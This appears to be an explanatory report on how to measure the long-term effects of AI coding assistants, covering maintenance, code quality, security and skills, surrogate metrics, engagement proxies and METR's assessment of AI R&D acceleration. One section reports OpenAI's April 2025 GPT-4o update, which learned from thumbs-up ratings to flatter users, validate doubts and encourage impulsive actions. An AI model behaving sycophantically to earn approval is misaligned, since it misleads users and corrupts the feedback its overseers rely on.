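Developers have to correct and extend finished software, often for years. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* cites an analysis that puts maintenance at around 70% of the total cost of software. An AI assistant can make this later work harder or easier, but usage metrics barely measure the effect, because vendors' dashboards stop tracking code once it is merged. If the code fails six months later and a colleague repairs it, the repair is recorded in a different log or not at all.

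### A time saving that rework cancels

Suppose a developer, Maya, can build a feature in 10 hours by hand or 8 with an assistant. The assisted version works, but its structure is harder to follow and it has one more bug. All the hours in this example are invented.

| Work | Who does it | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the feature | Maya | 10 hours | 8 hours |
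| Reviewing it | A colleague | 1 hour | 1.5 hours |
| Fixing bugs over the next six months | Colleagues | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| Adding the next feature on top of it | A colleague | 4 hours | 4.5 hours |
| Total | | 16 hours | 16 hours |

An employer who times only Maya's work will correctly measure a 20% saving, but her colleagues lose the two hours she gains. If they use the assistant to fix the extra bug, their token counts go up, and the rework looks like further adoption.

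The result depends on how long the code stays in use. If the team deletes the feature after a demonstration, only the first two rows count and the assistant saves an hour and a half. A better assistant could reduce the time spent on the code later, for example by writing clearer code or more tests than Maya would have.

### Measures of quality

Researchers can rarely follow every hour that people later spend on a piece of code, so they mostly use proxies.

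| Measure | What it counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Defects | Bugs that people report or fix | Popular software attracts more bug reports |
| Static-analysis warnings | Possible problems that a program finds by reading code without running it | Some are false alarms, and larger programs have more of them |
| Complexity | Branches, loops and nesting that make code hard to follow | The total grows with the size of the program |
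| Churn | How much new code developers soon change or delete | Developers also change code to improve it, and may leave bad code alone |
| Failed deployments | Releases that cause a fault and need an urgent fix or reversal | Teams define failure differently |
| Time to change | How long another person takes to modify the code | Experiments usually cover one small task |

The time it takes to change code comes closest to what an employer pays for, but it takes a lot of work to measure. Most of the large studies therefore use warnings, complexity or churn, which researchers can calculate from public code.

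### Warnings and complexity in open-source projects

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 open-source projects that adopted the Cursor editor between January 2024 and March 2025. It identified adopters by the configuration files that Cursor users can save with a project's code, and matched these projects with 1,380 others that used the same main programming language and had developed similarly over the preceding months. A difference-in-differences analysis gave these average effects.

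| Monthly outcome | Change after adopting Cursor |
|---|---|
| Commits | +3%, not significant |
| Lines added | +29% |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30% |
| Complexity | +42% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7%, not significant |

Commits rose by 55% in the first month, and projects added three to five times as many lines as they otherwise would have. After two months the gain in output had disappeared, but warnings and code complexity stayed high.

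Warnings and complexity are totals for the whole project, so both rise as a project adds code. The 42% increase in complexity doesn't mean that each line became 42% more complex. When He and colleagues accounted for project size and pace of development, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings and raised complexity by about 9%. Most of the increase therefore seems to come from having more code, although some of the code was also more complicated than it would have been without Cursor.

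The researchers think this build-up of complexity and warnings helps explain why output fell back. Their model links both to fewer new lines the following month. But they estimate that complexity would have to roughly triple to cancel Cursor's effect, so something else must have contributed. They suspect that many developers tried Cursor with enthusiasm, became frustrated and stopped. Output stayed higher in months when developers were still editing their Cursor configuration, but they may also be more likely to edit it when they are busy.

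A configuration file shows only that somebody set up Cursor. The effects on warnings and complexity were larger in projects where the people who edited those files made at least 80% of the commits, which makes it more likely that Cursor caused them. The comparison projects may have used other AI tools, so the study estimates the effect of adding Cursor to ordinary practice in 2024 and 2025, rather than the effect of using AI at all.

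A follow-up study, *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026), looked at projects that began accepting pull requests from coding agents. In the 401 projects with no sign of earlier AI tool use, commits rose by 36% and code complexity by 35%. In the 117 projects that had already used an AI code editor, commits hardly changed, but complexity rose by 43%. Complexity in this second group was already elevated two months before the first agent pull request, so agents may not have caused the whole increase.

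### Extra work for experienced maintainers

New code can also create extra work for particular people. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) examines Microsoft's open-source projects in the year before and the year after June 2021, when GitHub released a limited preview of Copilot. The preview officially supported five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript. The study compares 1,660 projects in those languages with 1,095 in others, such as Java and C++.

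Projects in the supported languages added about 18% more lines and received 4% more pull requests. For the same number of pull requests, rework rose by 2.4%, measured by the commits that developers added after submitting a pull request, usually in response to reviewers. This small increase could partly reflect more careful reviewing.

The division of labour changed more. Among 1,699 individual contributors, the quarter most active before Copilot's preview made 19% fewer commits afterwards and reviewed 6.5% more pull requests, while the least active quarter made 43.5% more commits. Xu and colleagues conclude that Copilot helped newcomers contribute more code and left the experts to check it. A typical expert reviewed about ten more pull requests a year.

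This is plausible, but the study had no data on who used Copilot. The pattern also resembles regression to the mean, in which unusually active people tend to do less the next year and unusually inactive people tend to do more, whatever tools they have. The comparison with other languages removes this effect only if it compares equally active contributors. The results also concern autocomplete from 2021 and 2022.

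People using agents can create work for maintainers with much less effort. Xu and colleagues report that in January 2026 the open-source project cURL stopped offering rewards for reports of security flaws, because AI-generated reports were taking up reviewers' time without identifying anything they could fix. Reviews have also become longer at companies that use agents.

Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed the same 95 professional engineers in October 2024 and April 2025. Participants reported spending less time on most development tasks, and 82% said they spent less time writing code. Their effort moved toward directing the AI, judging its output and correcting its mistakes, which the researchers call "supervisory engineering work".

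The engineers consistently felt more productive, but their reports of mental effort and uninterrupted work got worse. The survey had no comparison group and did not measure code quality. It included only people currently using an assistant, which excluded anyone who had given up on the tools before it began.

### Changing code that someone else wrote with AI

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether AI-assisted code is harder for people to maintain. The experiment ran in two phases in late 2024 with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a small Java web application for recipes, with or without an AI assistant. In the second, new participants each received one of those solutions at random and had to extend it without AI.

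| Second-phase result | Code written with AI (40 people) | Code written without AI (35 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to extend it | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Code quality score, out of 10 | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Share of lines that tests run | 70% | 70% |
| Participants' rating of their own productivity, out of 5 | 3.95 | 4.06 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for time ran from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower with AI-assisted code. The trial found no evidence that assisted code was harder to maintain, but it can't rule out a moderate slowdown or a large speedup. A further analysis suggested slightly better quality scores when the original author used AI habitually.

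In the first phase, the median time was 30.7% shorter with AI. Borg and colleagues let people work as they preferred instead of randomly assigning who used AI, so that figure is weaker evidence than the second-phase comparison.

The trial has some limitations. Only 75 of the 225 people assigned to the second phase submitted a valid solution, so the completion times exclude anyone who gave up because the code was too confusing. The application had about 2,500 lines, so participants could understand most of it in an afternoon. The developers who wrote the original code mostly used autocomplete and chat, and none of them handed the whole task to an autonomous agent.

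The quality score was a weak proxy in one respect, because it averages over files and penalizes known bad patterns but not volume. One first-phase participant pushed the AI as far as possible and added 10,788 lines, about 90% of which were comments, tests and a large outside library. That solution received the second-highest score of the phase, although somebody would have to maintain all those lines.

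Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, reached a less favourable result for code that agents write alone. They built pairs of tasks from 1,377 problems in four coding benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems:

1. The researchers emptied some functions in a real project, leaving only their names and inputs.
2. An agent wrote the missing code, and the researchers kept its version only if it passed the tests for the original behaviour.
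3. The agent then tackled a follow-up problem twice, once starting from its own version and once from the original human code.

The second step ensured that both versions worked, so any difference in the third step came from how they were written. In 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, agents solved fewer follow-up problems when they started from agent code than when they started from human code. They solved more in three combinations and the same number in one. The largest drop was from 45% to 32%. Across all models, agents succeeded from only one of the two starting points in 454 cases, and in 64% of those cases they succeeded from the human code.

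Standard measures of code complexity and length mostly failed to predict which cases would go wrong. Small differences in how the code checked inputs and handled errors were better predictors. This is a problem for studies that rely on complexity scores, because the scores can rise without later work getting harder and can leave out the features that make it harder.

The human code may have had an advantage unrelated to maintainability. The follow-up problems and their tests came from projects that had grown around that code, so the tests may depend on its particular way of handling errors. Patel and colleagues also ran each combination only once per problem and tested models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. An agent did all the follow-up work, so the result may not hold for people.

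### Passing tests and being ready to merge

Automated tests check whether code works correctly in particular cases. They are a quick way to judge an agent's work, and many benchmarks use nothing else. But a project's maintainers also care whether the code is readable, has its own tests and documentation, and follows the project's conventions.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared these standards on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Agents from early 2025 often wrote working code that the project could not easily use as it was. METR (2025) took one random attempt at each task and judged by hand whether maintainers could merge it without substantial extra work. The reviewers looked for five kinds of failure: wrong or missing core behaviour, too few tests, poor documentation, formatting errors and other problems with code quality. An agent can pass a benchmark's tests and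 still fail on any of the last four.

This helps explain how agents could do well on benchmarks while tools of the same generation slowed down the developers in METR's trial. Those developers had to meet their projects' standards before finishing a task, and someone had to do the work the tools left undone.

A larger follow-up used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of problems from open-source projects. Four maintainers of three of those projects reviewed 296 AI-generated contributions, according to The Decoder. After allowing for inconsistency in maintainers' decisions, METR (2026) concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the contributions that passed the tests.

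The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had only one attempt. A human contributor would normally read the reviewer's comments and try again, so METR does not treat the result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do. Still, a benchmark score of 60% shouldn't lead an employer to expect 60% of an agent's first attempts to be usable.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one specific change, so the tests may reject a different but correct solution. A pass rate can therefore overstate or understate how much useful work was done. Merging is a better measure, though maintainers sometimes merge code that later fails, or turn down good code because it doesn't fit their plans.

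### Reverts, rewritten code and failed deployments

Some problems appear only after code is merged. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) followed 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents and 4,027 from human developers for 90 days, using data from December 2024 to July 2025. One outcome was a revert, a commit that undoes an earlier change. Reverts are about the closest measure of failed deployments available in public data.

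| Author of the pull request | Reverted within 90 days | Compared with humans |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% | Significantly lower |
| Claude Code | 10.5% | No significant difference |
| Cursor | 11.4% | No significant difference |
| Human | 11.5% | |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% | No significant difference |
| Devin | 14.5% | Significantly higher |

These results give little support to the fear that agents' code is generally less reliable. They also aren't a fair way to rank the agents, because developers choose which tasks to give each one, and an agent that gets simple, well-defined tasks should have few reverts. The detection method is also rough. It checks later commits to the file that the pull request changed most for messages that look like reverts, so it may count a revert of someone else's change and miss a rewrite whose message doesn't look like a revert.

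In Kraishan's data, the difference between Claude Code and humans in the number of later commits to the same file was negligible. Kraishan's measure of churn divides that number by the number of lines in the original pull request, so a larger pull request scores lower for the same number of later commits. If two pull requests each need five later commits, one with 500 lines scores 1 per 100 lines and one with 50 lines scores 10. Claude Code's typical pull request had 495 changed lines, compared with 52 for humans, and its median churn was far lower, at 0.5 commits per 100 lines against 5.3.

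Earlier studies disagree about whether agents' code lasts longer than human code, possibly because they used different methods. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* tested this by running 88 versions of the analysis on 854,139 lines of code from 215 projects. Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than human code.

Developers changed code by Devin, which works alone, sooner in 15 of 22 versions of the cross-project analysis when every line was treated as independent. But one commit often changes hundreds of lines at once, so those lines amount to a single piece of evidence. When the researchers allowed for this, only three of the 22 versions still showed a difference, no more than chance would produce. Employers who read that developers soon rewrite AI code should therefore check whether the study treated lines changed in the same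 commit as independent.

Companies can measure failed deployments in their own systems. The DORA research programme asks about them in its yearly survey, and its 2025 report, *State of AI-assisted Software Development*, drew on responses from nearly 5,000 technology professionals. In it, greater AI use was associated with faster delivery but also with more instability, meaning more failed changes and unplanned repairs. The speed result differed from the previous year's, when DORA linked a 25% increase in AI adoption with an estimated 1.5% drop in delivery throughput and a 7.2% drop in stability.

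The change between the two years suggests that organizations learned to deliver more with AI before they learned to do so safely. But these are associations among survey answers. Organizations that adopt AI quickly may also take more risks with their releases, and the survey can't separate the effects of AI adoption from those of risk-taking.

### Security

Serious security flaws are an extreme example of problems that appear late, because the code can work perfectly until somebody attacks it. In an early study that Kraishan cites, roughly 40% of Copilot's completions were vulnerable in situations chosen for their security risks.

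*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) tested 47 participants on security-related programming tasks, some with an assistant built on an early OpenAI model and some without. Participants with the assistant wrote less secure code overall and were more likely to believe that it was secure. A survey of those users would therefore have been misleading about the security of their code. Another user study from the same period reached partly different conclusions, and both tested tools that are now several generations old.

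Kraishan's newer data are more favourable. In three common languages, 2.9% of agents' pull requests contained at least one suspicious pattern, compared with 4.6% of humans'. Much of the difference is because agents less often left passwords or access keys in the code. Claude Code was an exception at 9.5%, but its pull requests were much longer, so each was more likely to contain a suspicious pattern.

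Kraishan searched for text patterns and did not confirm that anyone could exploit the code they matched. Such searches can easily match harmless code. An early version of one pattern also matched ordinary lines that load other files, which inflated the count for its category about 150-fold before Kraishan corrected it. The method also misses flaws that depend on how several parts of a program interact, such as a page that shows one customer's data to another. The lower rate therefore suggests fewer careless mistakes but provides little evidence about design flaws.

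### Learning with an assistant

An assistant can also change what developers can do without it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes an Anthropic trial that tested this. The researchers asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete tasks with Trio, a Python library for handling several jobs at once. None of the engineers knew Trio well. The researchers randomly chose who could use an AI assistant for the tasks, then gave everyone a quiz to take without one.

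The engineers with AI learned less on average, scoring 50% on the quiz compared with 67% for those without it. They finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference was not statistically significant. Some handed over all the coding and did save time, and others did better on the quiz by using the assistant to build their understanding, for instance by asking it for explanations. But the engineers chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious ones might have scored well anyway.

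The wider evidence is less negative. Maier and colleagues also pooled ten studies of programming courses, covering 1,069 students. Students who learned with AI did slightly better in exams (Hedges' g = 0.14, 95% confidence interval −0.18 to 0.47), but the interval is wide enough that the average effect could be helpful, harmful or zero.

Results differed significantly depending on whether students in the AI group could still use AI during the exam, as they could in three of the ten studies. An exam with AI measures how well students work with the tool, which may be what an employer wants, while an exam without it measures what they have learned themselves. Students need that knowledge to notice when the tool is wrong.

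Both kinds of evidence concern people learning something new over hours or weeks, so they don't show whether experienced developers lose skills after years of delegating work to agents. If developers do, usage metrics would probably rise as their skills declined, because developers who can no longer do a task by hand have a strong reason to keep using the assistant.

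## Judging deployed AI systems by engagement

Companies that run chatbots, search engines and video sites judge them largely by engagement, meaning how often, how long and how actively people use them. Similarly, employers count how many of a coding assistant's suggestions their developers accept. Both rely on usage figures because these are available within days, while benefits such as reliable software can take months to appear. An early proxy is useful if changes that raise it also raise the benefit, and researchers in medicine and economics have worked out the conditions for this.

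### When one outcome can stand in for another

A trial of a heart drug may need five years to count deaths, so doctors would like to measure blood pressure after three months instead. Statisticians call a measure used this way a surrogate outcome. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict condition for surrogate outcomes. In this example, once you know a patient's blood pressure, also knowing whether they took the drug must not help you predict their chance of survival.

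With A for the treatment, S for the surrogate and Y for the final outcome, the condition is:

P(Y | S, A) = P(Y | S)

*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) breaks this into two requirements. First, the treatment must affect the outcome only through the surrogate. A drug that lowers blood pressure but damages the liver fails this requirement. Second, no unmeasured factor can influence both the surrogate and the outcome. Exercise is such a factor if it lowers blood pressure and also protects the heart in other ways. People with low blood pressure then live longer partly because they exercise, so a drug that lowers blood pressure by the same amount won't add as many years.

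A single measure rarely carries the whole effect of a treatment. The economists Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang therefore combine several early measures into a "surrogate index", which is a prediction of the final outcome. It takes three steps:

1. Use past records that contain both early and final outcomes to learn how one predicts the other.
2. Run a short randomized experiment and record only the early outcomes.
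3. Predict each participant's final outcome and compare the average predictions for the two groups.

If X stands for what researchers knew about each person beforehand, the index and the estimated effect are:

index(S, X) = E[Y | S, X]

effect = average index with the treatment − average index without it

According to *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026), the method needs a properly randomized experiment (or a good substitute), Prentice's condition, and "comparability", meaning that early outcomes predict final ones in the experiment as they did in past records.

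Suppose a company's records show that developers who finish x tasks in two weeks finish an average of 10x + 15 over six months. In a two-week experiment, developers with a new assistant finish an average of 5.4 tasks and the others finish 5. The formula predicts 69 tasks against 65 over six months, a gain of about 6%. That prediction will be too high if the assistant's code causes rework in the fourth month, because the two-week count doesn't include that rework. It could also be wrong if the records date from before coding agents, when the relationship between two-week and six-month output may have been different.

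### Higher acceptance, fewer finished tasks

Acceptance rate can fail Prentice's condition even when it correlates perfectly with finished work. For example, a hypothetical company might have three equally large groups of developers. Routine code makes suggestions easier to accept and tasks quicker to finish, so the groups with more routine work have higher acceptance rates and finish more work. The vendor then switches to shorter suggestions, which developers accept more often but find more disruptive.

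| Kind of work | Acceptance before | Tasks per month before | Acceptance after | Tasks per month after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, complicated code | 20% | 18 | 30% | 17.64 |
| A mixture | 30% | 20 | 40% | 19.6 |
| Routine code | 40% | 22 | 50% | 21.56 |
| Average | 30% | 20 | 40% | 19.6 |

After the change, acceptance rises by ten points for everyone, but finished tasks fall by 2%. Before the change, every ten points of acceptance was associated with two more finished tasks, so an analyst who relied on that pattern would have expected the average to rise from 20 tasks to 22.

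Prentice's condition requires that developers with the same acceptance rate finish the same number of tasks whether or not they have the new version. The condition fails here, because developers with a 30% rate finished 20 tasks with the old version and 17.64 with the new one. Acceptance rate doesn't capture the kind of work or how much the interruptions slow developers down.

Recalculating the correlation for the company's quarterly chart wouldn't reveal the loss, because the groups with higher acceptance still finish more tasks after the change. To detect the loss, the vendor would have to give the new version to a random half of the developers and compare how many tasks each half finishes. The correlation between acceptance and perceived productivity that Ziegler and colleagues found at GitHub is also a comparison across developers, so it can't be used to predict the effect of a product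 change.

### How often early engagement misleads

The surrogate paradox occurs when the proxy rises while the outcome falls. It seems to be uncommon on large online platforms. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most did not consider such reversals a widespread problem, though they agreed that the size of an effect often changes. At Pinterest, for example, a notification badge raised daily users by 7% at first and 2.5% later.

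Some of the best public evidence on whether early results predict later ones comes from Netflix. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared conclusions drawn from 14 days of data with results measured at 63 days. The two agreed about 95% of the time, but the early data would have missed as many as 35% of the changes that were clearly beneficial at 63 days.

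The reversals that do occur often involve quality, and a team that decides after a few weeks can make the wrong choice. Facebook removed some quality signals, including one against clickbait, from the ranking of posts for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had passed that of a comparison group.

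All of this evidence compares early engagement with later engagement or other business results. A 95% agreement rate at Netflix therefore doesn't show that more viewing is good for viewers, or that more prompts are good for developers. The experts also had trouble finding a better predictor than an early measurement of the outcome itself. An employer who wants to predict how many tasks developers will finish in six months will therefore probably do better to count the tasks they finish in two weeks than the suggestions they accept in that time.

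A well-built index can still do better than a single early measure. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that, after the first month, effects estimated with a surrogate index were indistinguishable from effects on actual revenue over 18 months. Choosing whom to target by early revenue alone did not detectably improve on the company's existing approach.

### When people use more than they want

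Even years of engagement data can mislead if people use a product more than they would like to. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to a party guest who absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who concludes the guest loves chips will refill the bowl, even though the guest may want it taken away.

In their model, each user has two ways of making decisions. "System 2" is thoughtful, and its preferences count as what the person really wants. "System 1" acts on impulse. The user looks at one item after another, such as posts or videos, under these rules:

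- Each item is worth v on average to system 2 until it has had enough, and worth nothing after that.
- Every item also costs W, the value of what the user could have been doing instead.
- After each item, system 2 still wants more with probability q.
- With probability p, an item appeals to system 1, and the user moves on to the next one without deciding whether to stop.

System 2 wants 1 ÷ (1 − q) items on average. Once it has had enough, impulse keeps the user there for another p ÷ (1 − p) items. This gives:

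session length = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

net value = v ÷ (1 − q) − W × session length

With invented values of v = 1.5 and W = 1, two very different changes have the same effect on session length.

| Content | Items wanted | Extra items from impulse | Session length | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (q = 0.9, p = 0) | 10 | 0 | 10 | +5 |
| More worthwhile (q ≈ 0.93, p = 0) | 14 | 0 | 14 | +7 |
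| More tempting (q = 0.9, p = 0.8) | 10 | 4 | 14 | +1 |
| More tempting still (q = 0.9, p = 0.9) | 10 | 9 | 19 | −4 |

When sessions grow from 10 items to 14, a platform can't tell from that whether its users are better or worse off. In the last row, the user can foresee, using system 2, that a visit will waste time, so they stop opening the app. Engagement therefore climbs as the content gets more tempting, then suddenly drops to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey" and note that the people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users.

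The platform in this model is trying to make its users happy, and goes wrong only because it assumes that what they do is what they want. Kleinberg and colleagues don't conclude that the platform should ignore engagement, since for some content more use does mean happier users. They suggest using other data, even in small amounts, to learn which content that is.

Impulsive use is probably less common with coding assistants than with video feeds, because developers usually stop when the task is done. It could still occur when a developer keeps prompting an agent after deciding that it would be better to fix the bug by hand. That is different from knowingly accepting slower work because it is less tiring.

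### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, suggests that user ratings can fail in a similar way to session length, even though users state directly whether they liked an answer. On 25 April 2025, the company finished releasing an update that made the model noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

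OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how user ratings became part of training. OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

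Besides using the ratings, the update changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that all these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked fine, and so did an A/B test that gave the new version to a small, randomly chosen group of users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy to check their doubts against. It released the update because the users who had tried it seemed to like it.

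The A/B test was a weak check because its measures included the same thumbs ratings that had helped train the model. If training pushes a model toward whatever earns a thumbs-up, a rise in thumbs-ups can't show that its answers have become more helpful. The change to the model altered what the ratings indicated, as happened with acceptance in the invented company.

OpenAI monitored usage and user feedback after the launch, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

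OpenAI then promised that problems with behaviour, such as deception or unreliability, could block a launch even when the A/B results are good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testers, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Weighting long-term satisfaction should help with flattery that people eventually tire of, but it won't catch bad advice if they never find out it was bad.

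### Ways to measure the benefit

A company can measure benefit for only some people or tasks, then use the results to check whether the metrics that are easier to collect reflect that benefit.

A company evaluating a coding assistant should choose the outcomes it will measure before it sees any data. If the assistant has no effect and the company tests 20 unrelated metrics at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant. The main outcome might be the number of tasks whose code is still working in the product 90 days later. The company could also set limits on cost and failed releases.

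*Measuring AI's Impact on Delivery Speed* (Shore, 2026) adapts the method of METR's first trial for ordinary teams. Developers still estimate each task in advance, and a coin flip still decides whether they can use AI on it. The company then compares the ratio of actual to estimated time with and without AI. If tasks typically take twice their estimate without AI and 1.5 times with it, AI saves 25% of the time, even though the estimates were always too optimistic.

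Shore recommends mixing the two kinds of task over the same period. Companies often simplify their procedures when they introduce AI, so anyone comparing this year with last year would attribute the gains from simpler procedures to the tool. Both groups of tasks should therefore get the simpler procedures. The method measures how fast a team finishes its work but not the value of that work.

Companies can also randomize people or teams.

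| What chance decides | Main cost | Problem when people won't give up AI |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks allow AI | Developers must estimate and time every task | They keep the most suitable tasks out of the trial |
| Who goes without the tool for months (a holdout group) | The group may miss a real benefit | Its members use other AI tools or drop out |
| Who gets training or reminders (random encouragement) | The study needs a lot of people | Almost everyone uses the tool already |
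| When each team gets the tool (staggered rollout) | Some teams wait, and the comparison ends when the last one starts | Waiting teams already use something similar |

Holdout groups are the best way to see slow effects, such as changes in skill or maintenance. But they require keeping two versions of the product working, and Sigerson and colleagues point out that the new version often keeps changing during the experiment. The experiment then measures the effect of a series of updates rather than of one tool. The measured effect also shrinks if people in the holdout group secretly use AI. If a tool raises output from 100 to 120 and half the holdout group uses a similar one, the group averages 110 and the tool appears to raise output by only 9% instead of 20%. Removing those people from the analysis could make the estimate even less accurate, because they may be the ones AI helps most.

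Random encouragement avoids forbidding anything. The company invites a random half of its developers to a training session, for example, and everyone remains free to use the tool or not. The effect on the people whom the invitation persuades is:

effect of use = difference in outcome ÷ difference in share using the tool

If 70% of the invited developers use the tool and finish an average of 20.4 tasks a month, while 50% of the others use it and finish 20, the estimate is 0.4 ÷ 0.2, or two extra tasks a month. This estimate applies only to people who start using the tool because of the invitation. It also assumes that the training helps only by getting people to use the tool, and not, for example, by teaching them to write better tests. The difference between the groups is a fifth of the effect being estimated, so the study needs about 25 times as many people as one in which everybody follows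 their assignment.

A staggered rollout is easier to defend to staff because everyone eventually gets the tool. Cui and colleagues randomized who got an assistant first in their company experiments. The design can miss harm that takes longer to appear than the rollout lasts. It can also make the comparison less clear if teams still waiting for the tool have to review code from teams that already have it.

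None of these designs works well once developers refuse to work without AI, as Becker and colleagues found in METR's second trial. A company can then compare two models, as METR's pilot did, or randomize something else developers will accept, such as token budgets or access to an automatic reviewer. Shore suggests comparing a lot of expensive AI with a little cheap AI. Such trials measure whether the next upgrade is worth its price, which is often what the company has to decide.

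Any study design needs some later checks. After three and six months, engineers can take a random sample of finished tasks from each group and count the bugs, reversals and hours of rework, ideally without knowing which tasks involved AI. Reviewing 50 tasks per group at an hour each would take 100 hours of skilled work. AI-written code may also be easy to recognize, so reviewers' opinions of AI could influence what they find.

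### Testing the proxy again

A company that has run a few of these experiments can check whether an easy-to-collect proxy metric would have led it to the same decisions. Sigerson and colleagues stress that a company can't validate a proxy without running at least some long experiments. They also warn that a proxy that works for one kind of change may fail for another, and that it can go out of date as products evolve. Acceptance rates from 2023 are of little use for judging agents in 2026, so a company should repeat the test whenever it moves to a new generation of tool.

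Goodhart's law applies to these proxies as well as to token leaderboards. One workshop participant gave the example of a platform where people who are active after seven days tend to stay for 60. If the platform sends everyone a notification on the seventh day, more of them will be active that day, but they may be no more likely to stay.

Past experiments can make a useless proxy look good. If chance puts more busy developers in one group, that group will both accept more suggestions and finish more tasks, even if the tool did nothing. Across many small experiments, the two measures will appear correlated. One remedy that Sigerson and colleagues describe is to split each experiment's participants at random, then measure the proxy in one half and the outcome in the other. Any real effect appears in both halves, but the chance differences in one half are unrelated to those in the other.

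The available experiments may also be a biased sample. Companies tend to stop tests that go badly, so they have less long-term evidence about harmful changes than about good ones. False reassurance about the harmful changes would do the most damage.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Some questions are too broad for a trial, such as whether Anthropic has reached the threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress in its safety policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes the threshold as met when the company observes or expects its AI to improve twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. A trial would require rerunning Anthropic's past year without Claude, which is impossible.

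METR instead combined several kinds of evidence in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, its staff examined Anthropic's data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR does not accept payment for such work but gets free tokens from the companies.

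METR mainly measured an outcome, the capability of Anthropic's models, rather than how much the staff used AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on an index of many benchmarks have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

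The estimate also depends on which models the data include. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding recent internal models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9.

AI may not have caused the faster rate, so METR also looked for other explanations. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025.

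Usage and self-report would have given much less consistent answers. Code per person at Anthropic rose eightfold, but the company's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Staff informally report that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, while Kwa's best guess from the amount of code in the second quarter of 2026 was about 2.5 times.

Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks a figure near the staff's is plausible. The argument starts from the doubled pace of progress:

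1. Progress comes from better methods as well as more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve two to three times as fast.
2. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If experiments and labour matter equally, the speedup in labour has to be the square of that, or four to nine times.
3. Easy discoveries run out sooner when research is faster, so keeping up the pace may now take a speedup of about ten times.

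The match with the staff's 12 is interesting but not strong confirmation, because Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain and squaring magnifies small changes to the first step. By the same rule, Kwa's 2.5 would make methods improve only about 1.6 times as fast. Some of the difference may be because Kwa's figure describes an earlier period.

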